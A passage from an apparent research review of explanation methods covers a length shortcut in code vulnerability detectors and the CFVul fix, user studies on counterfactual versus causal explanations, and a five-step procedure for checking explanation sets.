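At equal length, CodeBERT and CodeT5 usually ranked the flawed version higher, so they had learned something about flaws, but length had outweighed it. The other two models performed close to chance. The result also depended on the padding. When the comments contained only hyphens, CodeBERT ranked the flawed version higher 28 percent of the time at equal length, instead of 83 percent. This is another case of the replacement-value problem.

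The shortcut had not shown up in standard accuracy measures. CodeBERT ranked a randomly chosen vulnerable function above a harmless one 83.6 percent of the time, and a rule based only on length did so 81.3 percent. Bian and colleagues' repair, CFVul, trains the detector to score the flawed version of each pair higher when both have the same stated length. It then averages each prediction over a fixed list of lengths instead of using the function's real length. CFVul raised CodeBERT's figure for all pairs from 41.9 to 59.4 percent, while the ordinary accuracy measure fell from 83.6 to 80.6 percent.

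The reversal depends on the training data. BigVul has a weaker link between length and vulnerability, and it includes nearly all the repaired versions as harmless examples. When trained on BigVul, CodeBERT scored the flawed version higher in 60.2 percent of pairs. The figure fell to 45.3 percent after the researchers strengthened the link and removed the repaired versions.

The study tested detectors, not explanations, but its results weaken any evaluation that relies on annotated code. An explanation method that always highlighted the repaired statements would score very well against the annotations, even if the detector had mainly counted words. The counterfactual test could also mislead, because deleting the highlighted statements shortens the function, which may lower the probability regardless of their content. Deleting random statements of the same total length would reveal this effect.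 Nobody has shown that the graph-based detectors in Chu and colleagues' and Cao and colleagues' studies share the shortcut, but neither study compared flawed and repaired versions in this way.

### What people prefer and what helps them

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help a person predict it. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactual explanations, such as "if you had asked for a lower amount, your loan would have been approved", with causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan was not approved". Across four experiments, 731 people saw an AI system's decisions about drinking and driving or about chemical safety. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but predicted the system's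 decisions no more accurately with them than with the causal ones. When people made the decisions themselves, however, the counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than the causal ones did.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) found the same split in *Features of Explainability*, a study of 127 people and a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal limit for driving. Counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions compared with no explanation, but not compared with causal explanations. People still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

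Ratings of helpfulness are therefore poor evidence that an explanation improves understanding, and this also applies to the favourable ratings that five experts and students gave Coca. Neither experiment compared the two tests directly. A sentence with "because" names a cause without establishing that it is enough for the decision, so giving someone such a sentence is not the same as showing them a sufficient set.

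### A checking procedure

Even a correct result for one case can reveal very little about a complex model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex collection of functions that the model might be. They prove that a counterfactual explanation is not informative if all one knows is that the model is a smooth function, since such a function can do almost anything away from the two known points. Anchors are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if one knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its output cannot change too quickly or that the tree is shallow. For some methods, another remedy is to show that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case. An analyst who wants to draw wider conclusions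 should therefore repeat these checks on similar cases:

1. **Vary the replacement value.** Run both tests on the final set with at least two replacements that differ in kind, such as plain grey and infilling. A set that passes with only one of them is decisive relative to that choice. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) follows a milder version of this practice, averaging over ten random rearrangements of the features within each graph.
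2. **Rerun the search.** Use several random starts and count how often each input appears. Keep the decisions as well as the sets, since different sets that all pass mean something quite different from different sets that mostly fail.
3. **Look for alternative sets.** Forbid the search from using one member of the set at a time and see whether it finds another that passes. For the spam filter, forbidding "bank" leads to "prize" and "transfer", which are also decisive.
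4. **Compare with random sets of equal size.** Of the six possible pairs of words in the spam email, four pass the factual test and only two pass the counterfactual test. Passing the factual test is therefore weak evidence for a pair here. The comparison is especially important for networks that explain themselves, because Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, examined several of these, and Azzolin and colleagues cite their work as showing that such networks can seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations. For code or text, the random sets should also match in length.
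5. **Report both scores.** Give the pass rate for each test, the share of cases that pass both, the average size of the sets, and the share of cases in which the search found nothing. Include the replacement value and the formulas, because the names alone do not identify either test.
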